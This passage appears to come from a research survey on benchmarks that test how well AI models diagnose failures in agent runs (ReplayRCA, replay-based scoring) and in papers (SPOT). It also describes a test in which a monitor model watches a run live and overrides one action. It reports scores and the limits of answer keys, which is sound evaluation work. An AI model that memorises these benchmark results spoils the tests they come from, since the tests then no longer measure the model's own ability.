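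In one run, the agent sent a customer an inadequate email at step 43. Nine of thirteen models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one with the original email. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 instead went back to step 34 and made the agent look up an order it had not read. It then succeeded three times, compared with none with the original action. Two of the nine models that rewrote the email got the same score as the two Claude models. Both repairs worked, so a test that accepts only one step as the error would mark one of them wrong.

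Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest with 51.3 points, while GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36.1. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, and no difference between any two models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the test had scored models on agreement with the step that most other models chose, GPT-6 Astra would have come first.

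In a second test, a model watched each run live and could replace one action before it took effect, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs and only 3 of 25 successful ones, but its interventions raised the success rate by 30.6 points, compared with its score of 45.2 when it diagnosed the same failures afterwards. Noticing trouble was therefore much easier than fixing it, just as detecting a flawed proof is easier than locating its first error. Many of the interventions came early and made the agent look something up, which left it free to repeat its mistake later.

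### Areas without a good test

SPOT includes only errors that a model could find from the paper alone, so Son and colleagues removed reports that depended on other datasets, on code or on images in other papers. This leaves out false claims about somebody else's data, which are among the hardest errors for a reviewer to catch.

Law and regulation lack reliable answer keys. Shah and colleagues first developed their test on Indian rules for rooftop solar power, but the answer key, drafted by an AI assistant, failed their quality checks. They also cite a clinical benchmark, built with a language model's help, in which at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute.

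Replay gives a better standard of truth than labels do, but it needs an environment that a program can restore exactly. An email sent to a real customer, for example, can't be undone. The failures in ReplayRCA also come from small models. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, they got only three repeatable ones from 210 attempts, and the agent recovered from all three in most replays. In mathematics, stronger solvers make errors that are harder to catch. Finding out whether the same is true of stronger agents will take many more failed runs.
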